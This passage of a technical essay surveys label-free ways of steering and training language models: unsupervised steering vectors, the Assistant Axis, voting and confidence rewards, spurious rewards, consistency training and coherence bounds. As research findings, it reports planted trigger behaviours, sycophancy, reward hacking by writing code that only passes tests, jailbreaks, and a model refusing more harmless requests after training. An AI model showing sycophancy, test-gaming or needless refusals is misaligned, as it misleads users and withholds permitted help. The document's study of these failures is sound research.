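2. Average the activations over each reply, in the second-to-last layer, apply PCA to the 30 averages, and keep the first two directions.
3. Generate text while adding each direction, then while subtracting it.
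4. Have a judge model, a version of Llama 3, name the difference between the two texts in one word and decide which text shows more of it.

The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the last step is to choose which end counts as positive. In a published example, one end of a direction produces a casual "Hey Team!" announcement and the other produces one that begins "Greetings esteemed colleagues". The judge labeled the difference "formality", which made the pompous version the positive end. If the label had been "friendliness", the casual version would probably have been positive. The judge's instructions also limited it to labels that describe style rather than subject matter.

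Mallavarapu and Gu tested whether people care about these directions by asking eight annotators, before showing them any results, which style controls they would like for each of 20 prompts. With Qwen3.5-4B, the best of four models, 72.8% of the automatic labels matched a control that at least one annotator had requested. The method recovered 43.6% of each annotator's requests on average, close to the maximum of about 52% possible with two directions per prompt. Applying PCA to vectors that represent only the finished texts scored lower on both measures, at 38.4% and 21.2%, often because it picked up properties such as length. The annotators later saw texts from both ends of each direction and judged the label mostly or highly accurate in 75.6% of their ratings.

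The first figure depends on what counts as a match. Mallavarapu and Gu used a similarity score with a threshold of 0.65, which counts "snarkiness" as a match for "sarcasm". In a single run, 62.5% of labels matched at this threshold, 80% matched at 0.40, and 25% matched when the words had to be identical. The annotators also made about 31 requests per prompt in total, so a general label such as "formality" could match at least one request for many prompts. Comparing the labels for one prompt with the requests for another would show how much of the agreement is specific to the prompt.

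On an older DeepSeek chat model, only 35.3% of labels matched, because the replies varied mostly in structure and formatting. The method returns whatever varies most, which may not be a style anyone wants to control. Because PCA finds only variation, it also cannot find a trait that all 30 replies share, such as flattery in a model that flatters the user every time.

Mallavarapu and Gu found in preliminary tests that vectors made from labelled contrasts steered the model more strongly than their label-free ones. They suggest using the label-free method to discover possible controls and a few labels to build the ones people want. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) describe a similar trade-off for sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separate features. These networks supply large numbers of steering vectors, but there is no guarantee that any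 particular vector works, and users can't control which tasks the vectors cover.

### Did the model already have the behaviour?

A large effect could mean that the vector switched on something the model already had, or that it pushed the model into a state that ordinary text never produces. For skills, there is good evidence for the first explanation. A single fixed vector of a couple of thousand values, learned without any answers, is very unlikely to teach a model to multiply, so if accuracy rises on problems with new numbers, most of the necessary knowledge must already have been in the weights.

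Planted behaviours give more direct evidence. Mack and Turner fine-tuned models to declare their love of cheese whenever two numbers in an arithmetic problem were both zero. They then learned 100 vectors from a problem that did not trigger this, and still found some associated with planted behaviours. The search missed a subtler behaviour, in which the model swapped addition and multiplication for one pair of numbers. A small calculation error may change the later activations too little to score highly on this objective.

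Random vectors of the same length mostly led the model to rephrase its usual answer, so the learned vectors must point in directions that matter to the later layers. That doesn't prove that the model uses those directions the same way when it processes ordinary text.

The "Minecraft" vector shows why the difference matters. Mack and Turner learned it from a prompt that didn't mention the game, but it made the model answer questions about taming animals and finding diamonds as if they were about Minecraft. But the steered model recommended fish for taming a wolf, which is wrong in the game. The unsteered model answered correctly when asked about Minecraft directly. The vector therefore brought out the model's ability to talk about Minecraft while damaging its knowledge of the game. Other vectors made the model mix arithmetic with unrelated subjects, which is hard to interpret as a behaviour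 it had before.

An ability is also different from a tendency. If a vector makes a polite model insult people, the model can write insults, as anyone would expect from its training text. The result doesn't show that the model would insult a user without the vector, or that politeness was hiding its real character. The same caution applies to the learned vectors that weaken safety training. To show a tendency, a researcher would have to find ordinary prompts that lead to the behaviour, and check whether the activations then move along the learned direction.

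### Directions made from averages

Most steering vectors come from a simpler calculation, in which the researcher chooses the behaviour first. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) gives the standard formula:

v = mean(positive examples) − mean(negative examples).

The choice of examples defines the target. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), the positive texts come from prompts that produce the behaviour of interest, such as a preference for owls. The negative texts may come from prompts for a preference for eagles, in which case the vector represents owls as opposed to eagles. Negative texts about people who dislike birds would give a different vector.

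A variant called mean-centring uses a broad collection of ordinary text as the negative set, so the vector represents whatever distinguishes the chosen texts from that collection. The researcher doesn't have to write opposites, but what counts as ordinary now depends on the collection.

A two-dimensional example shows how much the comparison set can matter. The first coordinate of the activations measures warmth, and the second measures technical language. The researcher wants a vector for "kind doctor" and has replies by kind doctors, with average activations of (4, 3). The last two columns show how much a step of length one along the vector adds to each coordinate.

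| Comparison texts | Their average | Steering vector | Warmth added | Technical language added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies by cold doctors | (1, 3) | (3, 0) | 1.00 | 0 |
| Ordinary chat messages | (2, −1) | (2, 4) | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Letters between close friends | (5, 0) | (−1, 3) | −0.32 | 0.95 |

The kind doctors are the same in every row. Changing the comparison group from cold doctors to ordinary chat turns the vector by 63 degrees, and the vector then adds mostly technical language. Using letters between friends instead turns it by 108 degrees, and it then makes the model colder. All three calculations correctly measure how the kind doctors differ from the group they are compared with.

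Real models show the same dependence. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared seven ways of writing the training prompts, using 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. For the same behaviour, different prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Testing for the intended behaviour therefore doesn't determine which vector to use, much as it didn't with the 800 vectors for writing code.

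Researchers can use principal components instead of the difference between averages. In representation engineering, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, they often take the first principal component of the differences between paired activations. They still choose the pairs and the component's sign.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used both approaches to look for the character that a chat model normally plays. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost. Three models answered 240 questions in each role, under five instructions. After removing replies that did not fit the role, Lu and colleagues averaged the activations for each role, subtracted the average over all roles, and applied PCA.

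Lu and colleagues named the components by looking at the roles at each end. The first ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants, and the models' default behaviour was close to the evaluator end. The third was harder to name and differed between models. They put question marks after their suggested names for it, such as "empathetic to blunt".

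After using PCA to find out what to look for, Lu and colleagues specified the Assistant Axis themselves, as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the roles that the model fully played. In the middle layer, its cosine with the first component was above 0.71 in all three models. That is very high in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are almost perpendicular, but a cosine of 0.71 still corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees. They recommend using the difference between averages for other models, because the first component may not always represent the assistant.

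The axis compares the assistant's default character with the average of the listed roles, so it depends on which roles are on the list. If the list had contained mostly accountants and librarians, the average role would have been closer to the assistant, and the axis might have pointed from dull professionals to cheerful ones. The default character comes from the developer's training, so a high score means that the model is behaving as its developer trained it to, whether or not that behavior is good.

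Lu and colleagues found that models were more likely to give harmful answers when they had moved away from the assistant, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers. So the axis measures distance from the default and does not separate good characters from bad ones.

It can still be useful for safety. Lu and colleagues set a minimum τ for the activation's component along the axis v. Whenever an activation h falls below the minimum, they raise it:

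h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

If v has length one, τ is 5 and the component is 2, the minimum in the formula is −3, so the model adds 3v and the component becomes 5. Components above 5 don't change. With the best settings, this reduced harmful responses to prompts with harmful roles by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and τ by comparing harm and test scores, so what counts as a well-behaved assistant also depended partly on those measurements.

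Such tests can miss other changes. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models towards the assistant and had them complete sentences about their purpose, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and similar helpers, and much less often mentioned spiritual or religious purposes. This may not carry over to a finished assistant, but if it did, a developer trying only to make a model safer could also make it more secular, and none of these tests would detect it.

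## Training a model to agree with itself

After unsupervised steering, a person still has to choose among the behaviours it finds. Other methods remove the need for this choice by rewarding a model for giving the answer it already gives most often, or for being confident.

Methods that train a model to agree with itself build on a standard way of training models to reason. The model writes many solutions to a maths problem, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and reinforcement learning makes the matching solutions more probable. The label-free versions replace the correct answer with something they calculate from the model's own output.

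### Votes, confidence and entropy

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used a vote. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the test questions themselves, without the answers. For each question, the model writes 64 solutions, and the reward for a solution y is

r(y) = 1 if y ends in the most common answer, and 0 otherwise.

Researchers call this majority voting, but an answer can win with 20% of the votes if no other answer gets as many.

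Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward confidence instead. At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Their reward, self-certainty, measures how far these probabilities are from a uniform distribution U, averaged over the tokens of the response:

r(x, y) = (1/|y|) Σₜ KL(U ‖ πₜ),

where πₜ is the model's distribution at step t and KL is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Entropy minimization, which Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, rewards low uncertainty:

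r(x, y) = −(1/|y|) Σₜ H(πₜ), with H(p) = −Σ p log p.

Suppose the vocabulary had only four words. If all four are equally probable, self-certainty is 0 and the entropy is 1.39. If one word has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, self-certainty rises to 2.08 and the entropy falls to 0.17. Both values are the same whichever word has the 97%.

*Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2024) turns votes into preferences. The model writes k responses to a question, and the method pairs a response y⁺ that has the most common answer with a response y⁻ that has the least common one. It then applies direct preference optimization, the training method used in density-guided alignment, and gives each pair the weight

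w = [V(y⁺) − V(y⁻)] / k,

where V counts votes. With σ as the S-shaped function and π_old as the model before the update, the main part of the loss is

L = −w · log σ(β log[π(y⁺)/π_old(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π_old(y⁻)]).

If five of eight responses give one answer and a single response gives another, the weight is 0.5. A tie has a weight of zero, so the model isn't trained on it.

### When the wrong answer has more votes

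Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 40% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and spreads the remaining 10% over other answers. If the most common answer among 64 samples wins, the wrong answer wins about 78% of the time, the right one wins about 18%, and the rest are ties. With 256 samples, the wrong answer wins about 95% of the time, and with 1,000 it almost always wins. A larger sample gives a better estimate of the model's most likely answer, which here is wrong.

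He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive what happens next. If p is the current share of the winning answer and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model, the ideal update raises that share to

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

To keep the numbers simple, choose β so that e^(1/β) = 2, which doubles the odds of the winning answer in every round:

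| Round | Most common answer | Second answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 26.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 80.0% | 16.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 97.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

Accuracy falls from 40% to 2.4% in five rounds if the most common answer is wrong, and rises from 50% to 97% if it is right. The average reward rises equally fast in both cases, so a developer without labels can't tell from the reward whether the model is getting better or worse.

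He and colleagues prove that the model eventually gives the winning answer every time, as long as the same answer keeps winning. Real training takes smaller steps than the ideal update, and a few chance votes early on could change the winner when the vote is close.

Training can also help a model that is usually wrong. If the model gives the right answer only 20% of the time but gives no single wrong answer more than 5% of the time, the right answer wins the vote.

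### Gains on mathematics

Zuo and colleagues used voting to raise the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in maths, from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 problems of AIME, a difficult American school competition. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 46.7% to 83.4%. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 48.6% to 63.7% on the same set.

On AIME, only 37% of the votes initially picked the correct answer, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. When the vote picks a wrong answer, every solution with a different wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of zero, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit".

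The 92% is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose the most common answer is wrong and has 17% of the solutions, while the right answer has 5%. The other 78% are also wrong and earn nothing, so their rewards are correct. But only the most common answer earns a reward, so training on that problem still favours a wrong answer.

Something else must explain why the trained model's individual answers became more accurate than the original model's majority vote. One possibility is that practice on one problem helps with others. He et al. trained a model separately on six problems for which the solution with the highest reward was mostly wrong. Each time, the model went from wrong to right on two problems it hadn't trained on. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) looks for the explanation in whole batches of problems and examines whether the errors from wrong votes share a component. If they don't,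 the errors may largely cancel out, while useful habits such as working step by step add up.

On maths, rewarding a model for confidence works about as well as rewarding it for agreeing with a vote among its own answers. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems with different rewards. The table gives accuracies in percent, with programming tests in the last two columns.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
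|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Agarwal and colleagues likewise found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only to reduce its entropy did about as well as, or better than, versions trained on 60,000 labelled examples.

Some of these gains come from learning how to present an answer. A smaller model in Zhao and colleagues' experiments scored 0.2% on GSM8K at first because it produced repetitive text, and 71.1% after training with self-certainty. It can't have learned that much arithmetic from its own confidence. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) also reports especially large gains for models that initially had trouble following instructions, although models without this problem improved too.

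### Collapse

The gains don't last if training continues on a large dataset. He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, voting worked as well as training on the correct answers, but later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied the settings of five label-free rewards, and nearly all versions eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

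The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response produced very short answers, because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Entropy rewards produced repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. Models trained with voting and self-certainty rewards declined more slowly.

To look more closely at 25 problems, He and colleagues used an entropy reward to train a separate copy of the model on each one. Only three copies switched between a right and a wrong answer. The other 22 became more confident in their original answers.

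With a dataset of 128 problems or fewer, training stayed stable for 600 steps, but with 512 or more, it collapsed as the model learned to earn rewards without solving the problems. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes this to habits that affect all answers in the same way, such as a preference for a particular number. Such a habit earns reward on every problem at once, whereas what the model learns about a single problem earns reward only on that problem. In the paper's experiments, removing the shared influence of these habits prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse.

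This also limits the reassuring account of wrong votes. Unrelated errors may cancel out across a batch, but a shared bias grows with every problem.

How soon a model collapses depends on what it was like before training. Under voting, a Llama base model collapsed by step 40 and a Qwen base model by step 200, while a Qwen model with further training stayed stable. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from training on correct answers. He and colleagues therefore propose time to collapse as a label-free measure of a model's prior.

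### Rewards assigned at random

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested how much the reward matters by making it useless or wrong. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and measured the change on MATH-500:

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer | 27.1 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
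| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| The right answer format | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about maths, so the improvement must come from the model, the prompts or the training algorithm. According to the Interconnects article *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the model already wrote code in its reasoning about 65% of the time. This rose to more than 90% after training with spurious rewards, and solutions with code were more often correct.

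Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule that stops the algorithm from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set proportion, often 20%. A token at 2% reaches the limits at 1.6% and 2.4%. A token at 85% reaches the lower limit at 68% but can never reach the upper limit, which would be 102%. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, but clipping stops only the downward pushes on very probable tokens, so what the model already tends to do becomes even more common.

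This explanation is disputed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, lists two others. One is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark without such leaks, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The other is that strong models benefit more generally, since the clipping effect seems too small to explain the gains and some models outside the Qwen family also improved. The experiments used different prompts and settings, so the review leaves the question open.

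The prompt matters even when the reward is random. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 on random token sequences. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 27.1-point gain from voting is therefore weak evidence that the votes were informative, since random rewards gave a gain of 21.4. But in Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards did little for Llama models or made them worse, so Llama's 15-point gain from voting probably did depend on the votes. Like the randomly labelled examples that reproduced much of internal coherence maximization's success, random rewards show how much of a result the model's existing habits can produce.

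### Consistency training

Agreement between samples is only one kind of consistency. A developer may also want a model to give the same answer however a user phrases the question. Many models are sycophantic, meaning they tell users what they want to hear. A model that answers 4 when asked for 2 + 2 may still agree with a user who prefers 5.

At Google DeepMind, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, treated this as a failure of consistency. They started with a plain question and made a second version in which the user favours a wrong answer. The model answered the plain question, and they trained it to give the same response y to the second version, by minimising

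L = −log π(y | question with the user's opinion).

Another version of the method trains the model to have the same activations on both prompts, over the tokens after the added text. The table shows how often, in percent, models avoided the user's wrong answer on a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Before | Same responses | Same activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
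| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

Accuracy on the plain questions changed by 2.5 points at most. Gemini, which was the least sycophantic to begin with, improved least.

Irpan and colleagues also trained models to resist jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as role-play. Training on responses cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. But Gemini also refused more harmless requests that look dangerous. In one test, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. The researchers had picked the training run with the best combined score for safety and helpfulness. Other runs blocked fewer jailbreaks but answered more of the harmless requests, so the formula for combining the scores helped determine how cautious the model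 became.

The target of this training is the model's present behaviour on plain prompts. If a model gives bad advice when asked plainly and better advice when the user mentions being a doctor, this training would teach it to give the bad advice in both cases. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can make a model consistently unsafe. To avoid this, they used filters that came from people to keep only plain prompts on which the model already behaved well.

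People also decide which differences between prompts should not matter. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) gives an example with two versions of a prompt. In both, a user asks what to do with a small emergency fund, but in the second the user adds that they will take significant risks for higher returns. Training teaches the model to ignore this addition. The choice is understandable because the model had learned to give reckless financial advice, but many financial advisers would say that a client's attitude to risk is relevant.

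Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, applied seven consistency methods to models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Matching activations increased sycophancy by an average of 18.8 percentage points and reduced it in only two of 20 runs. Matching responses increased it by 10.0 points, but the direction varied enough between runs that this could be chance. They say their results differ from Google DeepMind's because their models started out sycophantic and often gave sycophantic responses even to plain prompts.

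This is probably part of the explanation, but it fits their published example poorly, because the plain prompt there asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and contains no opinion for the model to agree with.

The same two methods reduced reward hacking on plain prompts, such as writing code that only passes the tests, by 55.2 and 48.5 points. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy is a stable pattern, while reward hacking takes many forms and is easy to disrupt. For methods that train on a model's own answers, fine-tuning on one answer per prompt without any selection also reduced reward hacking, but it didn't increase sycophancy. Models already trained to follow instructions showed almost no net change in sycophancy. A developer therefore can't assume that consistency training will preserve a model's values, or use its effect on one fault to predict its effect on another.

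Another side effect of matching whole responses is that the model learns not to mention the user's opinion, because a plain response never mentions it. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that when a misleading cue still changed the answer after training, the models acknowledged the cue less often than before, which would make the problem harder to notice.

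Their alternative matches only how often a model follows the cue. If that happens in a share p of responses with the cue and p₀ without it, a response earns

r = −(p − p₀)(T − p),

where T is 1 if the response follows the cue and 0 if it doesn't. With p = 40% and p₀ = 5%, following the cue earns −0.21 and ignoring it earns +0.14. This reduced the influence of new kinds of cue at least as well as matching responses did, and mostly preserved the models' openness about them. The target is still the model's behaviour without the cue.

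### When the most common answer is a fair stand-in

Voting has a mathematical basis in Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which states that the majority vote of a large group is almost certainly right if the voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. But a thousand samples from one model are more like one person answering a thousand times than like a thousand jurors, because any misconception the model has affects all the samples.

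Voting can still work on maths problems because there are many possible wrong answers. One mistaken solution might give 17 and another 212, while correct solutions all give the same number. Multiple-choice questions have fewer possible wrong answers, and yes-or-no questions have only one, so every error there is a vote for the same answer. This may be one reason six models in Zuo and colleagues' main experiment gained 7 to 40 points on MATH-500 but never more than 5 on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. GPQA also requires knowledge that voting can't supply.

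Training on votes works for maths because different lines of reasoning tend to reach the same correct answer, which isn't the case for contested value questions. Suppose a user has learned that a friend's husband is having an affair and asks what to do. The model recommends staying out of it in 40% of its responses, telling the friend in 35%, and pressing the husband to confess in 25%. These shares may reflect disagreement among people, or just which advice is common in the training text. Training the model on its most common answer would make it recommend staying out of it nearly always, and users would no longer see the disagreement.

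It isn't even clear which answer is the most common. He and colleagues note that many general tasks lack suitable criteria for voting. In maths, a program can check whether two answers are the same number, but here somebody has to decide which recommendations count as the same:

| Answers that count as the same | Winning answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stay out of it | 40% |
| Telling the friend, pressing the husband | The friend should find out | 60% |
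| Staying out of it, pressing the husband | Don't tell the friend yourself | 65% |

The model's responses are the same in every row, but training would lead to different advice.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how checking maths solutions with an outside tool can stop a false but popular answer from gaining votes. For the question about the affair, the nearest equivalent would be an opinion poll, which could only show whether the model's most common answer is also the public's.

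## What the methods share: a prior settles the open choice

Training on votes strengthens whatever answer a model already favours, and the rule someone chose for deciding which answers count as the same can change which answer wins. In the other methods too, many results satisfy the stated objective, and something outside the objective selects among them.

| Method | What the objective fixes | What it leaves open | What settles the rest | Who controls that | How failure shows |
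|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search | Confident, opposite answers for a claim and its negation | Which feature gives those answers, and which group is "true" | Salience in the activations, template, layer, random start | Whoever collects the data and sets up the probe | A confident probe with a low loss that tracks something else |
| Internal coherence maximization (ICM) | Labels that predict one another, with few contradictions | Which predictable set of labels | The task sentence and the base model's associations | The sentence's author and the base model's developer | A stereotype that scores well |
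| Density-guided alignment | Preference for replies like earlier replies | Whether typical replies are good ones | Who posts, what moderators delete, the encoder | The community, its moderators and whoever selects it | Fluent replies that repeat the community's bad advice |
| Steering by largest effect | A big change in later activations | Which change is desirable | Prompt, layers and strength, then a ranking of the results | The researcher, or the developer of a judge model | Gibberish, or side effects that the vector's name misses |
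| Steering from averages | The difference between two sets of texts | Which difference somebody wanted | The comparison texts | Whoever assembles them | A "kind doctor" vector that mostly adds jargon |
| Training on votes or confidence | More of what the model already favours | Whether that answer is right | The model's habits and the rule for matching answers | The model's developer and the rule's author | Reward rises while accuracy falls |
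| Consistency training | The same behaviour on two versions of a prompt | Which behaviour | The model's response to the plain version | Whoever pairs the prompts | Reliable bad behaviour |

How a developer changes the target depends on the method. With ICM, a developer can replace "more helpful" with "more entertaining" in the task sentence and get different labels for the same data. Density-guided alignment has no such sentence, so a developer who wants more cautious replies about fasting has to add, remove or reweight posts. Probes are in between, because a new template changes the target of some probes, while others still track the most salient feature.

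A target that depends on one sentence is also easy to change by accident. Someone who shortens "helpful, harmless, and honest" to "good" may change the target while thinking they have only tidied the prompt. A target that depends on an archive of forum posts is harder to change by accident, but it takes longer to identify.

Some failures are obvious from the output, such as the repetitive text that entropy rewards eventually produce. In others, the developer's metric looks as good as it would if the method had found the intended target.

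### Coherence as a probability

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) put part of this pattern into mathematical form in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They consider a list of questions and a complete set of answers π, with one answer a₁, a₂ and so on for each question. The coherence of the set is

χ(π) = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to an answer given the earlier ones. The sum is the logarithm of the joint probability, the probability of getting all these answers together. This assumes that the order of the questions makes no difference, which is only roughly true of language models.

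Their example has two questions, about which sauce people put on burgers and which they have with fries. In a slightly simplified version, the probabilities are:

| | Mayonnaise on burgers | Mustard on burgers | Another sauce on burgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise with fries | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Ketchup with fries | 0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Another sauce with fries | 0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

If a model answers only the burger question, mayonnaise is the least probable answer, at 30% against 35% for each of the other two. The same is true of the fries question. But the most probable pair of answers, and so the most coherent, is mayonnaise for both.

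If these percentages are shares of a population, 70% of people never use mayonnaise, but the other 30% give the most coherent answers because they all agree, while the majority is divided among four combinations. On questions about religion or politics, a method that maximizes coherence could likewise select the outlook of a uniform minority over that of a larger but more varied group.

Coherence also measures how briefly one can describe the answers. An efficient code uses about −log₂ P bits to describe a set of answers with probability P, so the mayonnaise pair takes 1.74 bits and each of the others takes 2.51 bits. Maximizing coherence therefore means finding the answers with the shortest description, an old idea in statistics for avoiding needlessly complicated explanations.

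The length of a description depends on the prior used to build the code. In the example with ten yes-or-no questions, suppose the prior treats all 1,024 consistent labellings as equally probable. Each then takes exactly 10 bits to describe, and coherence gives no reason to choose one over another. A pretrained model gives some labellings shorter descriptions than others, and those differences come from its training text.

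### Debate, bootstrapping and ICM

With many questions, there are too many sets of answers to compare. Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical procedure that repeatedly picks one question and draws a new answer to it in view of the current answers to all the others. In the long run, each set comes up in proportion to its joint probability raised to a power β. With β = 1, the mayonnaise pair would come up 30% of the time, and with β = 5 about 79%. (The combinations at 0% need a tiny probability, or the sampler could never switch to or from mayonnaise.)

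In debate, two copies of a model argue for and against a claim. Qiu and colleagues treat this as Gibbs sampling with two questions, "Why is the claim correct?" and "Why is it incorrect?", where each copy revises its argument in response to the other's.

The match is exact if the copies take turns. In the published pseudocode, both copies revise at once, each responding to the other's previous argument, so their new arguments may not fit together. In the sauce example, a sampler that starts from mayonnaise on burgers and ketchup with fries would change both at once, perhaps to mustard and mayonnaise, and never reach a combination that anybody eats. Even if the two arguments answer each other perfectly, someone still has to judge which side is right, and the judge's standards become part of the target.

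In simple bootstrapping, the model answers the questions one at a time, with all its earlier answers in the prompt, and never revises them. This gives the same probabilities as Gibbs sampling at β = 1, but the proven match weakens as β moves away from 1. Finding the most coherent answers requires a high β.

ICM predicts each label from all the others, whereas coherence uses only the earlier ones. The two scores favour similar answers once the prompt has enough examples that adding more hardly changes the model's predictions. Using all the other labels takes more computation, which limits ICM to tasks with a few possible answers, such as "True" and "False".

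### A guarantee that depends on the prior

Why should coherent answers be accurate? Qiu and colleagues start with a case in which N of the questions have correct labels. They choose the set of answers with the highest value of

(share of labelled questions answered correctly) − √{[−2χ(π) + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)] / 2N},

where δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. The second term is a penalty for long descriptions. Among the enormous number of complicated answer sets, some will fit the labelled examples by luck. Only a few sets can have short descriptions, because a prior has only 100% of probability to distribute, so a lucky fit among them is less likely.

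If the correct answers to all the questions take L bits under the prior, the accuracy of the chosen set is at least

1 − √{[4L + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)] / N}.

Suppose there are 20,000 questions and δ is 5%. The formula then gives these guarantees:

| Length of the correct answers | Typical probability of each correct answer, given the earlier ones | Guaranteed accuracy with 1,000 labels | Guaranteed accuracy with 10,000 labels |
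|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 99.9% | 70% | 90% |
| 200 bits | 99.3% | 10% | 72% |
| 2,000 bits | 93.3% | None | 10% |

Even when a model gives each correct answer a probability of 93%, the formula guarantees nothing with 1,000 labels. The bound is therefore much too loose to explain the accuracies that label-free methods reach in experiments. It does show that the guarantee depends on the number of labels and on how probable the prior makes the correct answers.

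Their main result, Theorem 5.5, allows for uncertainty about the correct answers. Let D be the process that generates them, described as a probability distribution over complete sets of answers. In its simplest case, the bound has the form

accuracy ≥ (average accuracy of answers drawn from D) − A − B · [H(D) + KL(D ‖ P)],

where A and B depend on the number of labels and on δ. H(D) is the uncertainty in D itself, and KL(D ‖ P) is the average number of extra bits needed because the prior P differs from D. (The published statement has H(D) with the opposite sign, but the proof gives this one.) Only the last term depends on the prior, so the bound is highest when P is as close to D as possible. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the closest approximation available, since it has learned from the largest sample.

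The theorem requires log₂(1/δ) to be much larger than the description length, which Qiu and colleagues call a strong assumption. If the answers take 200 bits to describe, δ must be far below 2⁻²⁰⁰, and the term A alone would exceed 100% unless there were many more than 400 labels. Qiu and colleagues also point out that a method can maximize a lower bound without being the best in practice, and that they have not compared coherence with other penalties.

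ICM and its relatives have no labelled examples at all. For these methods, Qiu and colleagues suggest that the pretraining text plays the part of the labels. If B stands for what the model has already learned and A for its new answers, the chain rule of probability gives

log P(A | B) + log P(B) = log P(A, B).

B is fixed, so the most coherent new answers are the ones that fit best with what the model learned before. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that, with a suitable number of questions, choosing such answers is roughly equivalent to the procedure with labels. They give a heuristic argument but no proof.

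### What would generate the right answers about values?

For arithmetic, it is fairly clear what D should be. The correct answers follow from the rules of arithmetic, and most sums that people bother to write down are right, so a model trained on text assigns them high probabilities. For values, there are several candidates:

- If D is what people write, a pretrained model is an excellent approximation, but a guarantee of accuracy then only means that the method reproduces what people write.
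- If D is what a particular population would answer in a survey, the match depends on how much that population writes and how candidly.
- If D is what people would conclude after careful and informed reflection, there are few samples of it, and nobody can measure how far the prior is from them.
- If there are moral truths independent of opinion, the text is a good guide only to the extent that its authors recognised them.

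D is whatever the user of the theorem counts as correct, so the theorem applies equally to all of these and can't help anyone decide between them.

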